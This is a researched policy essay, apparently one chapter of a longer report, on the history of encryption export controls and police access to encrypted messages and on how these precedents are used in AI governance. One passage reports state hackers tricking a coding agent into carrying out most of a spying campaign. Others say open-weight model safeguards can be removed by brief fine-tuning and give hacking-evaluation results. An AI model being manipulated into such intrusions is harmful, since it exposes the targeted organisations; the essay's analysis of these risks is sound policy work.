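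The export rules also weakened security at home, although Americans could legally use any encryption they liked. Software companies made about half their sales abroad and preferred to maintain a single version of each product. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit keys in the United States, but far more Americans used the 40-bit version because they could download it.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary telephone calls with DES, using a Diffie-Hellman exchange to agree on a key. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt the alternative by promising to buy a large number of the new phones.

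The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. It was an attempt to separate the hazard of strong encryption from its benefits. The public would get Skipjack, an NSA cipher much stronger than DES, and the police could still listen with legal authority. The chip used key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of an encryption key so that the state can obtain it.

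Each chip had its own serial number and permanent key. The government would split that key into two shares, giving one to the Treasury and the other to the standards bureau, by then called the National Institute of Standards and Technology. If the key is 1011, for example, the shares could be 0110 and 1101. Writing a 1 wherever the shares differ and a 0 wherever they match gives back 1011. Neither share alone reveals anything about the key.

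When two phones connected, they agreed on a fresh key for that call. The chip encrypted the call's key with its own permanent key and sent the result, along with its serial number, in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Police who recorded the call could decrypt the outer layer of this block with a key common to all Clipper chips and read the serial number. They would then show their legal authority to the two agencies, combine the shares, recover the call's key and decrypt the call.

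Hardly anyone outside the government liked the plan. Only two of 320 public comments were positive, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a group that favours strong encryption. Many people did not trust federal agencies with the keys, and a database of everyone's keys would be an obvious target for spies. The NSA kept Skipjack secret, so most cryptographers could not check it, though an invited panel of experts found no significant weakness. The phones cost more than $1,000, while software could increasingly do the job for almost nothing. Foreign customers also had the problem that American agencies would hold the keys.

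Clipper was also voluntary, and Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that a sophisticated criminal would choose the one code to which the government held the keys. Less careful criminals might still have used it, because many use whatever comes with the phone, and officials hoped that large federal orders would make Clipper the usual choice. But to reach careful criminals, the government would have had to ban other kinds of encryption. The FBI favoured a ban, but the White House said it did not want one. The National Research Council thought a ban would be largely unenforceable, since people could encrypt a message with their own software before an escrowed device encrypted it again.

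In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that users could keep Skipjack's protection while making the access field useless to the police. The discovery made the front page of *The New York Times*. Kehl and colleagues call it the final blow to the Clipper chip. Blaze thinks it may have hastened Clipper's failure, but that the chip would have failed anyway because of the key database and the cost of special hardware. AT&T was the only company that produced a full product based on the chip.

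### Escrow without the chip

The government dropped the hardware but continued to pursue key escrow. In 1995 it proposed easing export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if approved private firms held copies of the keys. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build "key recovery" into later ones. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop it, and more than 50 eventually joined.

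Their commitment was doubtful. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security was a founding member, wrote in 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. That year a group of prominent cryptographers concluded that a system with key recovery would be less secure and more expensive than one without it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it.

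Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, interviewed 11 people from both sides about why the government gave up. Most thought the main reason was the technology companies' warning that foreigners would not buy escrowed products, but Richard George, a former NSA technical director, credited court rulings and public anger about privacy. Eleven people's memories of events more than 20 years earlier are limited evidence, especially since 55 were asked to take part, but the timing supports the majority view, because the policy collapsed soon after Europe turned it down.

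Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer when Clipper came out, told them that nobody had looked closely at the companies' claim. He suggested that keys for products sold in Turkey, for example, could have stayed in Turkey under Turkish court orders. That might have satisfied some foreign governments, but their citizens could still have objected, particularly where the courts do little to restrain the police.

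### Why the controls gave way

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Sharing it inside the United States was legal, but copies soon spread abroad, and in 1993 customs officials began investigating Zimmermann for exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason, and by then nobody could have recalled the program.

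PGP threatened the government's plans less than its fame suggests, because most people found it too hard to use. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that the NSA expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. He thought the agency would happily have let them all write encryption software as long as no company with revenue above $10 million a year did. The agency was worried instead about encryption built into ordinary products.

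The export rules also faced a constitutional challenge on free speech grounds. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that they allowed the export of hash functions, which produce a short fingerprint of a file and keep nothing secret. He wrote Snuffle, a short program that turned a hash function into a cipher. When the government would not let him publish it without a licence, he sued. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, but then withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place.

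Phil Karn, an engineer, had less success with a similar argument. The State Department let him export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code, and a judge dismissed his challenge in 1996. The distinction was hard to defend, since in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned books of PGP's source code, which Americans had legally exported, and rebuilt the program. But the lawsuits may not have influenced the White House much. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired its group on encryption, recalled that they never came up in briefings as relevant to key escrow.

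Companies had more success pointing to foreign competition. A trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993, and a university study in 1999 found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing them. These counts overstated the competition somewhat. When the National Research Council examined brochures for some of the foreign products, it found basic errors. One product, for example, accepted a key a single character long. But the Council had no reason to think specialised American products were better on average. A 1996 government study found no general-purpose foreign software, such as a word processor, with encryption built in. Foreign companies were therefore more of a future threat than a present one, but they still worried an industry that depended on exports.

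The Council's committee concluded in 1996 that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that no law should bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government should relax but not abolish export controls. Officials often said that outsiders would see things differently if they knew the secret evidence. Thirteen of the 16 members had security clearances and found that the secret material was not essential to the argument.

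In November 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, though most strong products still needed a licence. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had backed Bernstein's lawsuit, showed how weak 56-bit keys had become by building a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Two months later the government let companies export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, a modest concession now that such keys could be broken.

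The larger change came in September 1999, when the White House announced it would remove nearly all export limits on retail encryption products, whatever the key length. The new rules took effect in January 2000 and also covered freely published source code. Restrictions remained on sales to foreign governments and to countries under sanctions.

### What the delay achieved

Supporters of the export controls wanted to delay the spread of encryption. Senior intelligence officials accepted that it would spread and eventually make their work harder, and the controls plainly failed as a permanent barrier. Licensing also gave the officials a detailed look at new products and some influence over their design.

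There is some evidence that the export controls succeeded. In 1996 much of the traffic that intelligence agencies intercepted around the world was still unencrypted. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, so limiting their products was bound to affect foreign users. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had meaningfully slowed the use of encryption.

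It is hard to say how much the export controls reduced the use of encryption abroad. Most Americans did not use encryption either, although they were free to, which suggests that many people did not care about it. The comparison is imperfect, because the export rules also weakened the products Americans could easily get. The controls did nothing to stop major powers, which designed their own ciphers. They probably preserved more intelligence about smaller governments and organisations that relied on commercial software. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot weigh that intelligence against the lost sales and poorer security. A 1998 study projected that American companies would lose $35–95 billion over five years, but the controls ended before anyone could test the forecast.

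The benefit to ordinary police work was probably small at the time. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who had publicly defended Clipper, later said the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption in the 1990s. Even in 2010, according to Blaze, American police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures predate the spread of encrypted smartphones and messaging apps, which have since led governments to seek new access laws. In 2021 Baker said the NSA had been right about criminals and terrorists, and that the harm was only beginning to show.

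### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

Software companies had complied with the export rules by building weak encryption settings into their products alongside the strong ones. A browser and a website chose a setting at the start of each connection. After 2000 nobody needed the weak settings, but many programs still contained them.

In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker who could interfere with a connection make vulnerable browsers accept a 512-bit RSA key, the old export limit. By then an attacker could break such a key within hours, using about $100 of rented computing time, and then steal passwords. FREAK affected Apple and Android devices and hundreds of thousands of websites, possibly millions. Two months later another team announced Logjam, which similarly made both sides of a Diffie-Hellman exchange use a prime that was too small. Kehl and colleagues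 call both flaws a direct result of the export policy. That is mostly fair, although engineers had had 15 years to remove the old settings.

Vermeer also links weakened export ciphers to flaws that researchers disclosed in 2023 in TETRA, a European radio standard that police and emergency services use in many countries. One of its ciphers, designed for easy export, cut an 80-bit key to 32 bits. At the speed of the MIT student's computer in 1996, trying every 32-bit key would take less than an hour and a half.

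## Strong cryptography since 2000: police access to encrypted messages

For about a decade after the export controls ended, strong encryption caused the police less trouble than they had feared. A typical email or chat service encrypted messages on their way to its servers and kept the keys, so police with a warrant could get the text from the company even though nobody could read it by tapping the line. Companies then began designing services so that they held no keys. Since about 2014, governments have sought exceptional access, meaning any built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data without the user's key.

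### What a warrant can obtain

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices have the keys. The two devices can agree on a key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, and the company that carries their messages learns no more than an eavesdropper would. Apple's iMessage has worked this way since 2011. WhatsApp finished switching its billion users over in April 2016, and Facebook Messenger began making end-to-end encryption the default in December 2023. Because these services encrypted messages by default, people no longer had to seek out a program like PGP and learn to use it.

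Since 2014, Apple has encrypted most of the data on an iPhone with keys that depend on the owner's passcode, which Apple doesn't know.

| Where the message is | Who controls the key | What the company can give the police |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat service | The company | The text |
| End-to-end encrypted chat | The users | At most, who contacted whom and when |
| Standard cloud backup of that chat | Usually the company | Often the text |
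| End-to-end encrypted backup | The user | Account details, but not the text |
| Locked phone | The user, through the passcode | Nothing that is only on the phone |

Many users of encrypted chat apps back up their messages to a service that can read them, so backups have become one of the main subjects of dispute between governments and companies.

### The case for access

Officials say they are trying to keep a power they already had. A judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, car or parcels, and a British government spokesperson told Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, that "the online world is no different". The comparison has some force, because the police can eventually get through any front door but cannot force open a well-encrypted message.

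In terrorism and organised crime cases, the police usually have a suspect and want to know what the suspect is planning. In child abuse cases, companies often find the suspect by scanning messages for known abuse images. End-to-end encryption stops companies from doing this on their servers, so the police may never have a suspect to name in a warrant.

Britain's National Crime Agency has estimated that reports from technology companies lead to about 800 arrests and protect about 1,200 children a month. These figures cover all reports, including those about material that end-to-end encryption would not hide. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports, received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Encryption probably explains part of the fall, but the centre had also started letting companies combine reports about the same viral material.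 Many reports concern copies of the same material; Facebook found that six videos accounted for more than half of the abuse material it reported in two months of 2020.

The FBI overstated its best-known figure on encryption. It said that encryption had kept it out of nearly 7,800 devices in a single year, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once. The true number was reportedly between 1,000 and 2,000. Wiretap statistics are more reliable. American police encountered encryption in only a handful of wiretaps in 2010, but in 2019 they encountered it in more than 400 of about 3,200, and in most of those they could not read the messages. The count may understate the problem, because detectives who expect encryption may not bother to apply for a wiretap. It also doesn't show how many investigations failed because police couldn't read messages.

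### "Keys Under Doormats"

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) set out the standard technical reply. Its 15 authors included Whitfield Diffie and several others who had also argued over the Clipper chip.

They argued that exceptional access would make secure software more complicated. Good messaging apps delete each key soon after using it, so a thief who steals today's keys cannot read last month's messages. To give the police access, the app would have to keep the old keys or encrypt a copy of each one for somebody else, and either change would undo some of that protection. Any new feature can also interact with existing ones in ways that engineers miss, and testing would be harder if the police wanted to keep the method secret.

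Somebody would then have to guard the means of access. A thief who stole a master key could read everyone's messages instead of one user's, so spies would spend far more to get it. Splitting the key between two agencies would help, but both would have to use their shares often and quickly, which would make the shares harder to protect.

Other governments would want access too. A company that builds access for Britain will struggle to tell China that it is impossible. According to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), Chinese counter-terrorism law already requires telecom operators and internet companies to provide decryption support. Separate keys for each country would not settle which government may read a message from a German in Turkey to an American in France.

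These arguments don't prove that safe exceptional access is impossible. Apple already guards the keys that certify its software updates, which a thief could use to do enormous damage. But Apple needs those keys only when it releases software, whereas police forces would want access every day. Abelson and colleagues asked anyone who wanted access to offer a concrete technical proposal, which was fair, since engineers can only test a particular design.

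### Salt Typhoon

In late 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers, whom security researchers call Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. The hackers stole large numbers of call records and intercepted the communications of some people in government and politics. They also copied information the companies had gathered for court-ordered surveillance. Since 1994 American law has required telephone companies to make their networks easy to wiretap.

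The theft of surveillance records is good evidence for the argument about concentrated targets, because China could use such records to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. The rest of the episode is less clear evidence. The hackers often got in through known flaws in network equipment, and a phone company can listen to ordinary calls with or without a wiretap system. The public evidence does not show how much the wiretap system helped the hackers.

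That December the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, the kind the FBI had been complaining about for a decade. The FBI also wanted people to encrypt more, but one of its officials recommended "responsibly managed encryption", the bureau's term for encryption that a company can undo for a court.

### Unlocking a single phone

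In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone that the husband had used for work. The FBI could not try every passcode, because the phone imposed delays after wrong guesses and might erase its data after ten. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these limits. At about 80 milliseconds a guess, the FBI could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in 13 minutes, or every six-digit code in 22 hours.

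The order was meant to leave everyone else's phone secure. The police would need the phone itself and a court's permission, and only Apple could certify the software. Apple replied that the software might leak and that other courts would order the company to use it. The second objection was right, since the Manhattan district attorney said he had 175 locked iPhones waiting to be opened.

The FBI dropped the case in March after an outside company unlocked the phone, reportedly for a fee of about $900,000. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the bureau's technical staff had not asked all their outside contacts for help until shortly before the government went to court. No higher court ruled on whether the government could compel Apple to write such software.

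### The silent participant

In 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, suggested giving investigators access to encrypted messages through the mechanism that adds people to group chats. When someone joins a group, the company's server sends the newcomer's public key to the other phones, which then encrypt messages for that person too. The company would add an investigator in the same way, but the phones would not notify their users.

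This scheme would not change the encryption, would apply only to the chats named in a warrant, and would need no master key. Levy and Robinson compared it to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone wires. Martin recalls that they also argued that the details of any such scheme would probably become public and that criminals would not simply switch services.

In 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, objected that users would no longer know who could read their messages. Nobody knows in advance whose chats a court will name, so the app on every phone would have to be able to hide a participant. A hacker or dishonest employee who gained control of that function could add a listener to any conversation.

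The proposal was better targeted than key escrow, but it has become harder to carry out. Since 2023 Apple and WhatsApp have introduced public logs that help users detect an unexpected key. To hide an investigator reliably, the companies would now have to weaken those checks for everyone.

### Scanning on the device

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to look for child abuse images without reading everyone's photos. An iPhone would compute a fingerprint of each photo before uploading it to iCloud, Apple's storage service, and compare that fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Apple would be able to see the matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches, and its staff would check them before reporting the user.

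The threshold made accidental accusations very unlikely. Apple assumed one false match in a million photos, so an account with 10,000 photos would have about a 1% chance of even one false match and essentially no chance of 30. The plan came closer than the others to separating harm from benefit, because ordinary users have no reason to send known abuse images. But it was less useful to the police, because it could not find new images or reveal a terrorist's plans.

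Critics were more worried about the list of fingerprints. The same software could search for a banned cartoon or a photograph of a protest, and users would not be able to tell. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries, but that promise would offer little protection if a new law required the searches. Within weeks, researchers also created pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. That October, *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a paper by several contributors to *Keys Under Doormats* and others, argued that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices.

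Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. On the same day it announced Advanced Data Protection, which offers end-to-end encryption for most iCloud data, including backups and photos.

### The United Kingdom's orders to Apple

Advanced Data Protection soon led to a dispute between Apple and the British government. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can issue secret "technical capability notices". These require companies to change their services so that they can help investigators (Schneier, 2026, *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*). In February 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that Apple had received one, and Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users that month.

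American officials objected to the first notice, which reportedly covered users worldwide. Britain reportedly withdrew it and later issued another believed to cover only British users, according to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the tribunal that hears such cases dismissed Apple's first challenge. Apple has since brought another, and Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have their own case.

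On 19 November 2026, three judges of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that even confirming this would harm national security. The judges did not publish the notice or decide whether it was lawful. The parties are aiming for a hearing on its lawfulness in the first half of 2027.

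Apple questions whether the act allows ministers to regulate the security features Apple offers, and whether the notice goes further than necessary. The government says it only wants Apple to keep an ability that the company has used to help the police for years. Apple has that ability for standard iCloud accounts, because it holds the keys, but cannot keep it for accounts with Advanced Data Protection without changing what makes the feature secure. Withdrawing the feature gives the police more access, but the same change exposes British backups to anyone who breaks into Apple's systems.

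### The European Union and Australia

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services to search for child abuse, even in end-to-end encrypted messages. Rudl (2026) recounts in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament rejected scanning encrypted messages and that the member states eventually did too. Negotiators have provisionally left such messages out of the permanent law.

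EU governments and Parliament are still arguing about unencrypted messages. At least nine governments want to let companies search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament would allow searches only for known images, and only among specific users with prior approval. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports that important points were still open on 2 December 2026, six days before the next round of talks. Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the proposal, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists had just urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning.

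Until the permanent law is ready, companies rely on a temporary exemption from EU privacy rules to scan messages. The old exemption lapsed on 3 April 2026. In July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject a new one and 276 voted to keep it, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. Rejection at that stage required a majority of all 720 members, so the new exemption survived.

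Parliament added a clause excluding communications "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied" (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). The words "will be" appear to rule out scanning a message on the phone before encrypting it. *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (Bertuzzi and Genovese, 2026) reports that the member states accepted the change on 23 July, with 25 in favour. The exemption runs until 3 April 2028, but the Council, which represents the member states, says that accepting the clause does not commit it to the same position on the permanent law, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

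Australia's Assistance and Access Act of December 2018 tries to set a legal limit on the help agencies can demand from companies. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or, with ministers' approval, order it to build a new one. They cannot make a company introduce a "systemic weakness", which the act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness aimed at a particular person's device is allowed, unless it would put other people's secure information at risk.

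This definition clearly states the goal of targeted access but gives engineers no method for achieving it. The silent participant illustrates the difficulty, because investigators would use it against one suspect but every copy of the app would contain it. Published reports on the act show that police have relied almost entirely on voluntary requests, so the act's strongest powers have had little public testing.

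### Other ways to get evidence

Meanwhile, police have found evidence that does not require companies to decrypt messages. Much of it is metadata, such as who contacted whom, when and from where. Mobile phones create far more metadata than landlines did, and it can place a suspect at a crime scene or reveal the members of a gang. But it seldom proves what people said, and some services keep very little of it. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, can give a court little more than the dates a user signed up and last connected.

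Police can also hack a suspect's device and read messages before it encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The largest known case involved EncroChat, a company that, according to investigators, sold its modified phones mainly to criminals. In spring 2020 French and Dutch police used its servers to install software that copied messages from the phones. The FBI secretly ran another phone company, ANOM, with help from the Australian police. Criminals recommended ANOM phones to each other, and every message also went to the police.

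| | EncroChat | ANOM |
|---|---|---|
| Messages collected | 115 million conversations | 27 million messages |
| Users or phones | More than 60,000 users | About 12,000 phones |
| Arrests | 6,558 by June 2023 | More than 800 by June 2021 |
| Cocaine seized | 103.5 tonnes | More than 8 tonnes |
| Money seized or frozen | About €900 million | More than $48 million |

The EncroChat totals cover three years of follow-up, while the ANOM totals date from the week the operation became public, so comparing them does not show which operation worked better. Some of the suspects would probably have gone to prison without either operation.

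ANOM worked much like the GCHQ officials' silent participant, but the police sold it almost entirely to criminals, so it was far less dangerous to the public than the same function would be in WhatsApp. Police operations against criminals' phones still raised legal difficulties. France kept its method of intercepting EncroChat messages secret, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that criminal courts must disregard evidence if defendants cannot effectively challenge it and it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict.

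Hacking also puts the public at risk. It often relies on flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about, and if an agency keeps one secret, every device with that flaw stays vulnerable. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals by using a flaw that the NSA had found and exploited for years. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw only after losing control of its hacking tools.

### Adaptation or loss?

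The police have adapted quite well against organised crime. Gangs need to communicate and are valuable enough targets to justify an expensive operation, and the EncroChat hack gave detectives more evidence than most wiretaps had. That success may be hard to repeat, because criminals who distrust specialist phones can use the same free apps as everyone else. Hacking those users one at a time is slow, which protects the public from mass surveillance but also leaves out many ordinary cases, such as an assault investigated by a local force that cannot spend $900,000 on hacking a phone.

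Terrorism is harder to judge. Intelligence agencies can hack known suspects and map their contacts, but they may not have time to do so before an attack. The plots they miss or stop also often remain secret.

The loss is clearest in child abuse cases. Police can infiltrate forums and seize phones, and companies can look for adults who contact many children they don't know. These methods find some offenders but do not replace scanning messages, which can identify someone nobody suspected. An abuser who shares images only with a few trusted people in an encrypted chat may stay hidden until a child or someone in the group tells the police.

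## How these precedents are used in arguments about advanced AI

People who want rules for advanced AI have cited nearly every case described so far. They tend to cite fission if they think governments can monitor the hardware, and cryptography if they think the software will spread anyway. A few hope for a safer replacement and cite CFCs.

### Matching the model to the technology

Vermeer, who compared four technologies in 2024 for the research organisation RAND, thinks the right model depends on what AI turns out to be like. The table shows some of the features Vermeer considers most relevant.

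| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risk | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High cost of entry | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer thinks an "IAEA for AI" might work if AI is dangerous and expensive, it depends on hardware that governments can monitor, and governments are worried enough to reach an agreement. If AI poses little risk, private bodies could set the standards, as they do for the Internet. AI that is dangerous but cheap to build would be harder to govern. For that case, Vermeer warns against copying the encryption controls, which set national security against the economy. Genetic engineering would be a better model, because trusted scientific bodies turned researchers' shared norms into guidelines.

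That last recommendation is the weakest. The "No" for dual use describes policy at the time of Asilomar, whose organisers left weapons off the agenda, so the model offers little guidance on deliberate misuse. Norms also fail when one person ignores them. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies despite public calls for a moratorium, and Vermeer counts this as a failure of governance.

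Vermeer also thought in 2024 that AI catastrophe scenarios were too vague to bring governments together. At least one danger has since become easier to describe. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how Chinese state-backed hackers tricked a coding agent made by the American company Anthropic into doing 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and governments are still far from the kind of agreement that followed Hiroshima.

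### What scholars take from the nuclear age

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews the 43 that qualified and sorts them into four problem areas: early control of a powerful technology, security and strategy between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The proposals vary widely. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could deter countries from racing for AI dominance, much as the threat of retaliation deters a nuclear attack. Other researchers study how nuclear power stations report accidents.

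Hatz's main finding is that many uses of the analogy don't require AI to be much like nuclear technology. Strategists can take a precise vocabulary from nuclear history and learn which methods are likely to fail. The history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once seriously considered giving the bomb to an international authority. But Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, which probably excluded some of the analogy's critics. The review is good evidence of how researchers use the comparison, but it doesn't test whether the lessons they draw are right.

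In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a long study of the Baruch Plan, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that radical schemes can become official policy in a crisis, but that some supporters are insincere and others soon change their minds. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, because monitoring thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to Stalin like a threat to the Soviet Union's survival. AI inspections could face the same problem, since an inspector who sees enough of a data centre to rule out a forbidden project may also see trade secrets or military work.

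Zaidi and Dafoe also see AI as harder to govern because there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful, whereas more bombs add little once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack. They warn that the episode is a single case, so they give more weight to how officials reasoned at each step than to how the talks ended.

Some writers draw more hopeful lessons. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts the failure of the Baruch Plan with SALT, the talks that limited American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s, which it presents as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. In *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, Trager (2022) suggests letting a few countries keep advanced autonomous weapons and offering security guarantees to countries that forgo them. This proposal is realistic about what powerful countries will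 accept, but it would probably cause the same resentment as the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

### Like fission: hardware that others can watch

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The machines that print the best chips come from one Dutch company, ASML. Officials can count chips, and a large cluster of them needs a lot of electricity. If chips are to AI what uranium is to bombs, inspectors could enforce a limit without judging what anyone's software is for.

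*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work. Manufacturers would register every advanced chip, and cloud companies would check the identity of anyone renting large numbers of them. A chip could also come with a licence for a fixed amount of computing, after which it would stop until an authority renewed the licence. An international body modelled partly on the IAEA would audit the records. Eventually, manufacturers might seal each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that records its work, though such hardware is not yet on sale. That could ease the monitoring problem that Zaidi and Dafoe describe, because the record could prove that a chip had stayed within its limits without revealing the details of its work.

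The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty along these lines to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations chips perform. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which European law presumes a model poses systemic risk. It would cover clusters equivalent to 16 or more H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at 40% of that speed would need about five years to reach the banned level.

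The argument depends on whether dangerous AI will keep needing so many specialized chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 figures that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance in the United States and about 15% in China, so an agreement between those two governments would currently cover most of it.

But Gomes also reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about two months. Leading models use far more compute, so smuggling on this scale would not be enough to train one, but it could easily be enough to exceed MIRI's limit.

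Better training methods are a bigger problem for the fission argument than smuggling. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in about four and a half years, and could escape even MIRI's monitoring. Their data end in 2023, and the pace may be faster now. The steeper price falls that people often quote, such as 280-fold in two years, are for running a finished model, not for training one. Al Ramiah and colleagues also concede that developers can now train a model across scattered sites with about a hundredth of the data traffic they used to need, so limiting the size of each cluster is less useful.

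MIRI proposes restricting research as well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) would prohibit work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that new methods could weaken it and that the political will is missing. A research ban would also be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can work out a better method on a whiteboard. Comparing chips with uranium is reasonable for today's largest training runs, but the comparison gets weaker as methods improve.

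### Like cryptography: files that anyone can copy

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Some developers publish theirs, and nobody can recall them afterwards, just as prosecutors could not have recalled PGP. Researchers also publish their methods and take what they know to new employers. Woodward and Rogoyski think open-weight models raise the same problem that defeated the encryption controls of the 1990s. Gomes doubts that any one country's restrictions can contain such models, because the files are easy to copy across borders. Gomes adds that restrictions may push users towards providers with little oversight. Safeguards offer little protection once the weights are public, because users can remove them within minutes by training the model on a few dozen examples.

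The strongest version of this argument is that controls can cause delay but nothing more. Woodward and Rogoyski say simply that the encryption controls failed, which is too harsh, since the National Research Council found that they had meaningfully slowed the spread of encryption. For AI, the main question is how long the delay lasts and whether defenders can use the time.

Recent tests suggest it lasts months rather than years. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and British and American government institutes measured how well it could hack. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

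| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The gap is large on the hardest tasks. But a downloadable model can now sometimes break into a weakly defended network from start to finish, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the public versions would help an attacker less than the versions in the table. The results also cover only hacking.

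Hardware also limits the comparison with cryptography. PGP ran on any home computer, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers in the file), which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them all in memory would take 18 H100 GPUs. Anyone can copy the file, but only people with expensive hardware can run it at a useful speed. The comparison is stronger for smaller models, which already run on ordinary computers. It will also apply to abilities like Kimi K3's once developers can fit them into a smaller model.

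### Like CFCs: a safer design

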